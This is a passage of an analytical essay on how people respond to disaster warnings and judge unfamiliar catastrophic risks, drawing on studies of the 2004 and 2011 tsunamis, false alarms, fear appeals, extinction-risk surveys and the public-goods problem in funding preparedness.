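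In *Evacuation*, a World Bank note on lessons from disasters, Ishiwatari and Arakida mention another possible explanation, that the islanders had moved their towns to higher ground after 1907. Moving may have helped in some places, but it can't account for Langi, where the wave destroyed every house.

The ethnographic study describes a man who had moved to the area from Nias, a neighbouring island. He doubted the story, which he had heard from neighbours rather than from his family. When the others ran for the hills in 2004, he walked down to the shore to check, and believed the story only when he saw a large, dark wave coming. He survived and told the researchers about it. His case is weak evidence on its own, but he had the same terrain and the same few minutes to escape as the people who ran.

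The hills made escape possible, and the story probably got people into them in time. The story worked only because people could feel the earthquake. In Sri Lanka and east Africa, where the waves arrived hours later, nobody had felt any shaking, so only an official warning could have alerted people. On Simeulue an official warning would have come too late, because even a good system needs at least ten minutes to analyse the data.

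People who know to go uphill after a strong earthquake may still wait for an official order. *Knowledge, attitude, and practices of tsunami-prone communities, Nias, Indonesia* reports a later survey on the island, in which 77 per cent of people said they would go uphill immediately after a strong earthquake lasting more than 20 seconds. Thirty per cent said they would wait for the government to order an evacuation, so some must have said both.

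### Kamaishi, 2011

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 killed more than 1,000 of the about 40,000 people in Kamaishi, a city on Japan's north-east coast. Only five of the city's roughly 2,900 primary and junior high school pupils died, and newspapers called the others' survival a miracle.

The schools had been preparing for years with help from Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University. Fewer than one pupil in ten evacuated during an alarm in 2006, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*. The schools then taught five to ten hours a year on tsunamis and held regular drills. Katada and Kanai (2016), who helped design the lessons and so aren't neutral judges, argue in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity* that most disaster education fails because it either frightens children or only gives them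 facts, and that it should teach them to act on their own judgement.

In the district of Unosumai, two neighbouring schools stood about 800 metres from the sea. The pupils gave up a plan to shelter on the third floor and went uphill, the older ones leading the younger by the hand. They then moved higher twice, each time because they saw that their refuge might not be high enough. Fraser and colleagues think this readiness to reassess, which the training had stressed, most likely saved many lives.

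The pupils' survival rate of 99.8 per cent, which Katada gave in the Japanese magazine Wedge (2011), is less informative than it looks. It covers all 14 of the city's schools, but the tsunami overwhelmed only three of them, according to The Japan Times' *Students credit survival to disaster preparedness drills* (2011). About 97 per cent of the whole population also survived. Comparing deaths is more useful. If pupils had died at the same rate as everyone else, the city would have lost roughly 75 of them instead of five. This comparison still somewhat overstates the effect of the lessons, because old people died at much higher rates than anyone else all along the coast.

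The time of day also helped, because the earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when most schools in the region still had pupils in their care. Nakahara and Ichikawa (2013) note in *Mortality in the 2011 Tsunami in Japan* that nearly 80 per cent of the school-age children who died were outside school, many because their parents had collected them or because they had already gone home. But timing can't be the whole explanation in Kamaishi. At Kamaishi Elementary, in the city centre, lessons had finished early and most pupils were out when the shaking began, yet all of them survived.

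Children did well along the whole coast of Iwate, the prefecture that includes Kamaishi, which is a stronger objection to the miracle story. Nakahara and Ichikawa compared Iwate's coast with northern Miyagi, which has the same narrow bays and steep hills. Adults died at similar or slightly lower rates in northern Miyagi, but children aged 5 to 14 died there at 2.6 times the Iwate rate. Deaths at one school account for much of the gap. Excluding that school reduces the ratio to 1.56, which chance would still not easily produce. Something protected Iwate's children in particular, and better preparation at school is a plausible explanation. The data can't confirm it, and they give no reason to credit Kamaishi's lessons alone.

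### Learning the wrong place to go

The pupils of Unosumai escaped from buildings that stood closer to the sea than the district's disaster prevention centre, where many of their neighbours took refuge. The two-storey centre had opened 13 months earlier and stood 4.3 metres above sea level. The water came almost to the ceiling of its upper floor. Kamaishi City's inquiry (2014) accepted an estimate that 241 people fled there, of whom 34 survived. The city later put the number of dead at 162.

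The centre had never been an official tsunami refuge. The city had planned it as a branch office with a fire station, and adopted the name partly because it could borrow more easily for a disaster facility. Sixty-eight residents practised going there in a tsunami drill in May 2010, and 101 did so on 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami. In court the city said it had let a neighbourhood association use the building because a central location would attract more participants. *Reconsidering the Concept of "Defect"* (Matsuoka, 2021), a legal article by a member of the inquiry, quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the name and the drills had led people to take the centre for a refuge.

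People in Unosumai did what they had practised, but rehearsal fixes an action in memory whether or not the action is right. At Okawa Elementary in northern Miyagi, teachers led pupils to the playground, as they had learned to do after an earthquake, but nobody had chosen a place to go in a tsunami. The children waited on the playground for 45 minutes, according to Time, and 74 of the 108 pupils died or went missing.

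Other kinds of knowledge slowed people down in similar ways, because people treated what they knew about earlier or expected waves as an upper limit. Japan's Cabinet Office (2012) interviewed residents of coastal settlements and heard of victims who had stayed because the tsunami of 1960 hadn't reached them. People living just outside the danger zones on official maps tended to leave later than those inside. The first official forecast for Iwate, three minutes after the earthquake, was for a wave of three metres, and some people in the town of Tarō trusted their ten-metre sea wall to stop it. The meteorological agency raised the forecast to six metres and then, 41 minutes after the first forecast, to ten.

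### Whether informed people panic

Disaster researchers have mostly found that people are more likely to underreact than to panic, though officials sometimes hold back warnings for fear of panic. Lindell and Perry write that panic is rare, and that people who respond badly to disasters usually lack information rather than the ability to think. In a government survey of people who escaped the 2011 tsunami, described by Ishiwatari and Arakida, 57 per cent had left immediately, 31 per cent had done something else first, and 11 per cent had left only when they could see the wave. About 70 per cent of this last group hadn't expected the water to reach them or hadn't been concerned about it.

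Whether a fleeing crowd is panicking depends on the definition. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined panic as flight in which people lose self-control and disregard one another, so a terrified crowd running uphill isn't necessarily panicking. He argued that fear alone doesn't cause panic, and that people must also feel they may be trapped, powerless and alone.

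Japanese tsunami education teaches *tendenko*, the rule that each person should escape separately, without waiting for relatives. It works only if families agree on it beforehand, so that parents trust the school to get their children to safety and don't drive towards the sea to fetch them. In 2011, parents in several towns died making that drive. The rule conflicts with the duty to help others. One of the five Kamaishi pupils who died was helping an elderly neighbour get ready to leave, as her lessons had encouraged her to do.

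Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that people in authority may fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters, amid reports of violence that turned out to be greatly exaggerated. Elite panic can do more damage than panic in a single household, because an official can withhold a warning from a whole city. But it is easy to call a decision panic in hindsight, and an official who waits for confirmation before ordering an evacuation may just be careful.

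Ordinary people sometimes flee when they shouldn't. In June 2017 pepper spray caused a stampede among football fans in a square in Turin, many of whom thought terrorists were attacking, and the crush injured more than 1,500 people. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but about 144,000 people left the area, most of them in good order. In both cases people could vividly imagine the danger but knew very little about what was happening. That seems a better reason to give people clear information than to withhold it, although a clear message isn't always available in time.

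### False alarms

If people learn that warnings are usually wrong, they may stop responding. In February 2010 Japan issued a major tsunami warning after an earthquake in Chile, and the waves that arrived were about half a metre high. Officials in Kesennuma and Natori told Fraser and colleagues that residents were complacent a year later because of this. The officials may be right, but nobody measured the effect.

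Tornadoes in the United States provide better data, because forecasters issue many warnings and roughly three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for storm strength and other differences. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

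Surveys have given mixed results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link in four surveys in the south-eastern states. Neither study found that people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate matched the actual rate, which counts against the idea that people keep track of false alarms and adjust their trust accordingly. The casualty figures are still a reason to take the effect seriously, but they don't show that forecasters should warn less often, since fewer warnings would also mean more tornadoes that arrive without one.

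Teaching people to expect false alarms may help. Kamaishi City's *To Protect Future Lives* (2025) tells residents that if they flee 100 times and no tsunami comes, they must still flee the 101st time. This advice is reasonable where fleeing means a ten-minute walk, but it would be much harder to follow if each evacuation cost a week's wages.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a Hawaii state employee mistakenly sent out a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should take shelter immediately, and that this was not a drill. The correction reached phones 38 minutes later, by which time a real missile from North Korea would have landed. Murthy and colleagues (2019), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, studied Twitter posts from that morning. During the alert, people tried to make sense of it, passed it on, looked for confirmation and expressed fear.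 Afterwards, many were angry, distrusted the authorities, or complained that they hadn't known what to do.

The posts fit the Protective Action Decision Model closely. The alert gave people a clear threat and told them to shelter, but many got stuck looking for a suitable place. Hawaii had restarted monthly tests of its attack siren only the month before, and hearing a test doesn't give people practice in getting to a shelter.

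### What a global catastrophe would lack

On Simeulue and in Kamaishi's schools, the earthquake was the warning. People only had to run to higher ground, which took no equipment and little money. The pupils had practised this, and the islanders had heard about it since childhood. The wave followed within minutes, so people had little time to doubt the warning, and within a day or so they knew whether they had been right to run.

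A nuclear attack would share some of these features. The warning might come minutes ahead, and the basic advice for people outside the zone of destruction, to get indoors and stay there, is almost as simple as running uphill. But they would feel nothing before the explosion, so they would have to trust a message on a phone, and few have rehearsed what to do. Sheltering also wouldn't help with food shortages in the following months.

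People can feel an earthquake begin, but most first learn of a pandemic from figures in the news, and the right response may change several times as scientists learn more. Lindell and Perry observe that when a hazard has no definite place or deadline, people tend to follow the news and put off acting. That tendency would be even more of a problem with a loss of control over AI, because there might be no visible sign, experts could disagree about whether it had begun, and households have no known protective step to rehearse. Drills might still help officials and companies if they knew which signals to act on and had the authority to do so.

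The islanders of Simeulue also had good reason to believe what they had heard. Many of the older ones had learned it from grandparents who survived the 1907 tsunami, and some could point to the hill a grandfather had climbed.

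## How people judge dangers they have never experienced

Nobody has lived through a nuclear winter or a loss of control over AI, so families have no stories about them like the *smong*. People have to judge these dangers from descriptions, which usually affect them less than experience does. When asked, many people give human extinction a surprisingly high probability, but they are reluctant to put preventing it ahead of healthcare or poverty. Frightening messages can make people more worried and more willing to tell others about a danger, but they are less effective at getting people to do things that take effort or depend on other people's cooperation.

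### Remembered examples and small chances

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often various things kill people. The respondents had a fair idea of which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about sixteen times as many, and that murder was more common than suicide. News coverage probably explains some of these errors, since a murder is far more likely than a heart attack to make the papers.

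The respondents tended to overestimate rare causes of death, so rarity alone doesn't make people neglect a danger. Tornadoes are rare, for example, but most people have seen pictures of them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that availability can push people towards action or away from it. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* suggests that some residents of New Orleans neglected a real danger because they could easily recall officials exaggerating earlier ones. When people judge a catastrophe that has never happened, they can recall only fiction and false alarms.

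People also respond differently to a small chance depending on whether they read the odds or watch what happens. In experiments published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave some participants a description of two gambles with the exact odds and had others press buttons to see what each gamble paid. Participants who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome was more likely than it was, while those who pressed buttons chose as if it was less likely, partly because many of them stopped before they had seen it.

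One person's life is a small sample for judging rare dangers. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, a person who lives to 80 has about a 92 per cent chance of never experiencing it (0.999^80 ≈ 0.92). Someone who has never experienced one and judges only by her own life will wrongly conclude that such things don't happen.

Even people who know the odds may treat a small chance as zero. In a 1993 study, Gary McClelland and colleagues found that some participants would pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, while others would pay much more than the loss they could expect on average. Someone in the first group would see no point in a programme that cut a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

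### Ten thousand expected deaths a year

Suppose a certain kind of pandemic has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people in the United States. The expected number of deaths is the chance multiplied by the toll, or 10,000 a year. Drunk-driving crashes kill about 12,000 people a year there, so by this measure the two dangers are about the same size.

People experience crashes and the pandemic very differently. Crashes kill people every day, and most towns have a family that has lost someone in one. The pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year, so there is a 90 per cent chance that a whole century will pass without it. Over that century, crashes at the present rate would kill 1.2 million people.

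If the government halved each danger, it would prevent about 6,000 road deaths and an expected 5,000 pandemic deaths a year. Statisticians would see the road deaths fall within a few years. But the pandemic programme would only raise the chance of a century without the pandemic from 90 to 95 per cent, so nobody could tell from the record whether it had worked.

Lipsitch (2016) argues that there is no ethical reason to treat unpredictable deaths differently from predictable ones. That seems right, but the two programmes may still deserve different budgets. Road deaths are counted, while the 1-in-1,000 chance is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. On the other hand, 10 million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, which makes them worse than the same number spread over a thousand years. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths leaves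 out this extra harm.

People also respond weakly to the number of victims, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Each group was given a different number of birds, and the average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raised the amount by only a tenth, perhaps because people in every group pictured a single oil-soaked bird.

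If people respond similarly to human deaths, they will underrate the largest catastrophes most. Someone who feels no worse about 10 million deaths than about 100,000 would treat the pandemic in the example as if it caused 100 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies neglect the rarest and worst risks. He named the problem by analogy with the tragedy of the commons, in which herders or fishing crews each gain by taking more of a shared resource until they ruin it. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that tragedy, for example by agreeing on quotas after watching a fishery decline, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once and may leave no survivors.

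Wiener blames both psychology and politics for the neglect of catastrophes that people have never experienced. People can't recall examples of them (he calls this the unavailability heuristic), and they go numb at the thought of mass death. The law also fails to deter those who create the risk, since a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets and a court can't fine anyone after civilisation has collapsed. He concludes that the best reason to act in advance is that people can't learn from experience, rather than that the risk is uncertain. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so they need careful analysis.

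Wiener writes that the public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers but less than experts about unfamiliar catastrophic risks. Recent surveys only partly support him. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and China how likely humanity was to go extinct within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent among 185 Americans and 15 per cent among 143 Chinese respondents, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers cite another survey in which 80 experts on extinction risk gave a median answer of 6 per cent.

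About three-quarters of respondents in each country put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or more, so most people don't treat the risk as zero when surveyed. But answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In an earlier study where people could say when they expected extinction, only 3.1 per cent chose a date within 100 years.

The public differs from experts more clearly over priorities. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Reducing car crashes, a very familiar cause of death, came last, so people can't simply be favouring familiar deaths over unfamiliar ones.

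Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be the top priority. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, far above people's own estimates of the risk. The researchers then tried to lower this threshold in two experiments with Americans.

In one exercise, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This comparison, meant to show how much worse extinction would be, lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. In the other, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. Their threshold hardly changed, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 12 to 5 per cent. Neither exercise made people give extinction more priority over problems such as healthcare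 and homelessness.

One explanation, which Coleman and colleagues think plausible, is that people's priorities are relatively fixed. But the two experiments' control groups had quite different priorities, averaging +0.54 in the first and −0.68 in the second on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have influenced them. Another possible explanation is that people understand the arithmetic but still think they owe more to those suffering now. In either case, a campaign that only persuades people that extinction is more likely than they thought may do little to change what they want governments to work on.

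### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end humanity's future.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public a version of this question. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying.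 The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Participants in Britain were asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, or the one between that catastrophe and extinction. Of the 213 who reached the question without any extra information, only 23 per cent chose the second. In a world of 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills 1.6 billion more, so anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first. The majority's answer is therefore not scope insensitivity. Most participants seem to have left out the people who might live later.

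Other groups in the same experiment considered different versions:

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

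Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims that they overlook the long term. The zebra and sterility versions fit this explanation, since both reduce immediate human suffering, although the sterility result in the United States could be due to chance. The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, and the description of a wonderful future more than tripled it.

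The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in another order, and there were more of these people in the group that got the reminder than in the group with no extra information. The pattern holds even if all of them are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The British shares would then be 19 per cent with no extra information, 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the wonderful future. A more serious worry is that the reminder told people to consider the long-term consequences and then spelled them out, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

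Schubert and colleagues also asked people who already regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, and 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This doesn't show whether the belief led them to the cause or they learned it through their involvement. Still, telling people what would be lost in extinction changed how bad they judged it to be, whereas teaching people to multiply chances by consequences did not change their priorities. Nobody in the 2019 experiments had to rank extinction against healthcare, so it is unclear whether telling people about the loss would change their priorities too.

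### What a flood changes

Floods let researchers compare people who live through a disaster with people who only watch it happen nearby. In *Only in My Backyard*, Xu combined flood maps of England with the donation records of 91,665 regular donors from 2011 to 2022. An English postcode covers about 15 households, so Xu could tell whether a flood had reached a donor's own postcode or only come within 200 metres of it. He compared changes in these donors' giving with changes among people in the same region who faced the same flood risk but stayed dry.

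Xu found that after a flood in their own postcode, people became two percentage points more likely to give to an environmental charity in a given year, a large change given that only 6 per cent of the comparison group gave to one. The effect was clear for about three years, and a second flood added another 3.8 points. The extra donations went to charities that work on climate change, while giving to other causes stayed the same. Giving did not change among people when neighbouring postcodes flooded but their own did not, even if this happened more than once.

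The neighbours had presumably seen the water and heard the same local news, so knowledge doesn't easily explain the difference. In a separate national survey, people who had been flooded didn't become more convinced that climate change threatened Britain. They did become less satisfied with their own environmental efforts, although that result was weaker in some of Xu's checks. Experience seems to have changed what people did but not how serious they thought the danger was.

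Only 734 of the donors were flooded, so a two-point rise means at most about 15 extra people giving in a typical year. They were also richer than average, and the floods were mostly small. Seventy per cent of British people already considered climate change a very serious threat, so that belief had little room to grow. Donations to a climate charity help with prevention, so the study provides little evidence on whether flooded households prepare better for the next flood.

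Some people respond to floods that don't reach them. Xu found that donors gave more after nearby floods if they lived in areas where people had more "universalist" values, meaning concern for everyone's welfare rather than mainly their own group's. In Economics Observatory's *How do climate disasters affect pro-environmental behaviour?*, he advises campaigners to explain what climate change could do to a household, such as raising its food and repair bills. His study doesn't test this advice, and he says elsewhere that believing in personal consequences may have less effect than a real flood.

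*Climate change is real. It's happening*, by Cutler and Lockwood, describes an experiment in six countries that gives the advice some support. The researchers asked more than 3,000 people to do a physically demanding task that earned money for charity. People who saw no message worked harder for a charity that fights hunger than for one that fights climate change. People were more willing to work for the climate charity if they saw a message that presented climate change as immediate and local, or one that called it a threat to their way of life and action against it patriotic. Telling people that 99 per cent of climate scientists agree was less effective.

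But a sense of distance may not be what keeps most people from acting. Van Valkengoed and colleagues, whose review Lab Manager describes, found no consistent evidence that seeing climate change as distant hinders action. In the polls they collected, more than half of people thought climate change was happening now or would happen soon. Messages can't make it seem much closer to people who think it is already happening.

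### Frightening messages

Frightening people is another way to make a description feel real. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled results from 127 articles on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't act. The appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical recipient ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. They worked better when they included a statement that people could protect themselves, and when the recommended action had to be done only once. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

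This counts against the popular view that fear simply paralyses people. It is also hard to reconcile with communication researcher Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model, which predicts that frightened people who see no way to cope will deny the danger. But much of the research concerned health, where people can make themselves safer by getting vaccinated or stopping smoking. Individuals have no comparable way to prevent a nuclear war.

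Climate change is a better test, because one person's efforts hardly affect it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Everyone then reported their climate beliefs, which policies they supported, and whether they would use social media to share a fact about eating less meat.

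Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The frightening message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message, and did so even among people who doubted climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

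Boredom may account for some of the drop in tree planting. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who had spent more time on the survey may have been less willing to search for digits. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. The researchers suggest that a vivid account of climate change may also make planting a tree seem futile.

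In the same experiment, making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other approach, but reduced tree planting. This conflicts with Cutler and Lockwood's six-country study, in which a message of that kind made people work harder. The two studies used different tasks that took different amounts of time, and neither task resembles insulating a house or joining a campaign, so it would be unwise to rely on either result alone.

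A message that presented climate action as patriotic worked in the United States, Brazil, France and Israel but backfired in Germany, Belgium and Russia, according to *Effects of system-sanctioned framing on climate awareness and environmental action*. The country-level results were exploratory, and with 63 countries, some differences will arise by chance.

Preventing a global catastrophe usually takes cooperation, which is harder to get than a donation. In *We care, but delegate*, Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation and donations in Italy, first in an online survey of a representative sample and then in a laboratory where students played for real money. Participants watched a video about future natural disasters caused by climate change, a video about climate migration, or a neutral video.

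The participants then played a game in which members of a group pay into a common pot. If the pot falls short of a target, everyone may lose the money they have kept. In the laboratory, participants played in groups of four, and the chance of loss if a group missed the target was either 10 or 90 per cent. Each player does best if the others pay enough to reach the target and she pays little.

The disaster video raised environmental concern in the survey by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Students who saw it gave about 0.24 standard deviations more to Greenpeace. When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, they also thought people should pay more into the pot. But they didn't pay more themselves in either version of the game, and they didn't expect the others to.

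Capezzone and colleagues conclude that people hold back because they fear others will take advantage of them. This fits the results well, since a gift to Greenpeace does some good whatever anyone else does. They also suggest that people leave the problem to institutions they trust, which is more speculative. If they are right about the fear, a warning about a shared danger should also give people some reason to believe others will do their part.

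### When knowing more goes with worrying less

Accurate knowledge of past disasters doesn't necessarily make people more concerned about future ones. The World Bank paper *Do More Informed Citizens Make Better Climate Policy Decisions?* (Lokshin, Torre and colleagues, 2024) used a 2023 survey of about 1,000 households in each of 37 countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. The survey asked how many people had died in the 1984 Bhopal chemical leak, the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the 2010 Haiti earthquake and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

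Most people underestimated the deaths in Bhopal and Haiti and greatly overestimated those from the nuclear accidents. Almost 17 per cent thought Chernobyl had killed a million people or more, while the estimates that Lokshin and colleagues cite run from 50 to 4,000. People who overestimated the deaths were more likely to believe that humans cause climate change and that it would affect them personally, and were more willing to pay higher taxes to fight it. The differences were small. People whose overestimation was one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to believe that climate change would affect them and 2.3 points more likely to be willing to pay the tax.

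Lokshin and colleagues doubt that one belief causes the other. They think some people are more sensitive to threats in general and so imagine both higher death tolls and a worse climate. Respondents who had felt anxious in the week before the survey were more likely to do both. If this explanation is right, correcting people's figures for Chernobyl wouldn't make them care less about the climate.

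The paper's title overstates what the data can show. People who underestimated the deaths were less concerned about climate change, so the direction of the mistake matters as well as its size. Some respondents may have included the tsunami's more than 19,500 deaths in their answer for Fukushima. More than a third answered "do not know" for all four disasters. In the same survey, people with more education were more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and someone can be well informed about the climate without remembering how many people died at Bhopal.

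Politics may matter more than any of these facts. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues, whom Lokshin and colleagues cite, published a survey of about 1,500 American adults that tested their knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers. On average, people who scored higher were, if anything, slightly less worried about climate change. But higher scores went with more worry among people with an egalitarian and communal outlook and less worry among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups were most divided among the highest scorers.

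Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends over it, so it is in her interest to agree with the people around her. People who reason well are also better at finding arguments for what they already think. If he is right, more science lessons would widen the division.

Later research suggests that political divisions are wider among more educated people only on some subjects and in some places. Using other American surveys, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that people with more education and science knowledge were more politically divided over climate change and stem cell research, but found little sign of this for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. In a study of 64 countries published in 2021, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues found that in less developed countries, more educated people believed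 more strongly in climate change, whatever their politics. In more developed countries, right-wing views weakened this link but didn't reverse it.

The kind of knowledge matters as well. In a study published in 2016, Jing Shi and colleagues tested people in six countries, including China, Germany and the United States, on several kinds of climate knowledge, and took account of their values. People who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, but those who knew more about its physical characteristics were no more concerned, and in some countries less. Kahan had tested general science knowledge, which includes neither. His finding is therefore a good reason not to expect science lessons to settle an argument that is already political, but a weak reason to avoid telling people about a danger on which the parties haven't yet taken sides.

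## How public concern reaches government, and why preparation is underfunded

Households can store water and learn an escape route, but they can't look for new viruses abroad or keep a vaccine factory on standby. Protection against the largest risks depends mostly on governments, which spend much less on it than most researchers in the field recommend. One reason is that a country pays the whole cost of its measures and gets only part of the benefit. Another is that politicians get little credit when a disaster does less damage than it might have. Surveys suggest that voters, who are often blamed too, like the idea of preparing more than officials realize.

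### Why the largest risks need governments

A public good is something that is hard to stop anyone from using, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2023/2024* (2024) gives the Pythagorean theorem as an example. Protection from a pandemic is similar. If doctors in Uganda spot a new virus and contain it, people in Peru are safer whether or not Peru contributed. Every country therefore has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding.

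A national government can solve this problem by taxing everyone. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) points out, in discussing cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, that no world government can tax countries. Each country therefore decides for itself how much to contribute. Treaties are voluntary too. *Financing Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026), from Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers, notes that countries can create a pact against the spread of nuclear weapons but can't force anyone to sign it.

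A country that considers only its own interest will pay for a measure if:

its share of the benefit × the total benefit > the cost

Suppose countries are considering a network of laboratories to detect new viruses. The first $10 billion would prevent $100 billion of expected damage worldwide, and each further $10 billion would prevent less. One large country would get 25 per cent of the benefit and a smaller one 5 per cent.

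| Spending | Damage prevented worldwide | Benefit to the large country | Benefit to the smaller country |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Second $10 billion | $60 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| Third $10 billion | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fourth $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |

The large country would pay the first $20 billion by itself, because each half brings it more than $10 billion in benefits. The smaller country would pay nothing and still gain $8 billion. Nobody would pay the third $10 billion, although it would prevent $30 billion in damage.

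The best amount for the world to spend is $30 billion. *Global Public Goods* (2023) explains that spending should rise until the total that everyone would pay for a little more equals the cost of providing it. If countries split the third $10 billion in proportion to their benefits, the large country would pay $2.5 billion and gain $7.5 billion. But each country would do even better if the others paid and it didn't.

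Free-riding probably isn't the main reason a country as large as the United States neglects the worst risks. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending, even without the argument that humanity's long-term future matters most. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. A programme that cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save an expected 34,000 of the country's 340 million people, which at $10 million each is worth $340 billion to Americans alone. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the 1 in 10,000 figure has to be a guess. But even if it were ten times too high, the programme would still be worth $34 billion to the country that paid for it.

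A higher risk of extinction may make a society less willing to invest in preventing it. In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), greater danger makes people less patient, because future benefits are worth less if there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. The effect is probably small at the level of risk most people believe in. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues typically put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5 per cent, or roughly 0.05 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit due in 50 years loses only about 2.5 per cent of its value, compared with nearly two-thirds at a risk of 2 per cent a year.

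### What voters reward

Domestic politics may explain why a country neglects measures that would pay for themselves at home. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for spending on disasters. They matched federal spending in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending went mostly to people who had suffered losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness spending paid for measures such as flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning.

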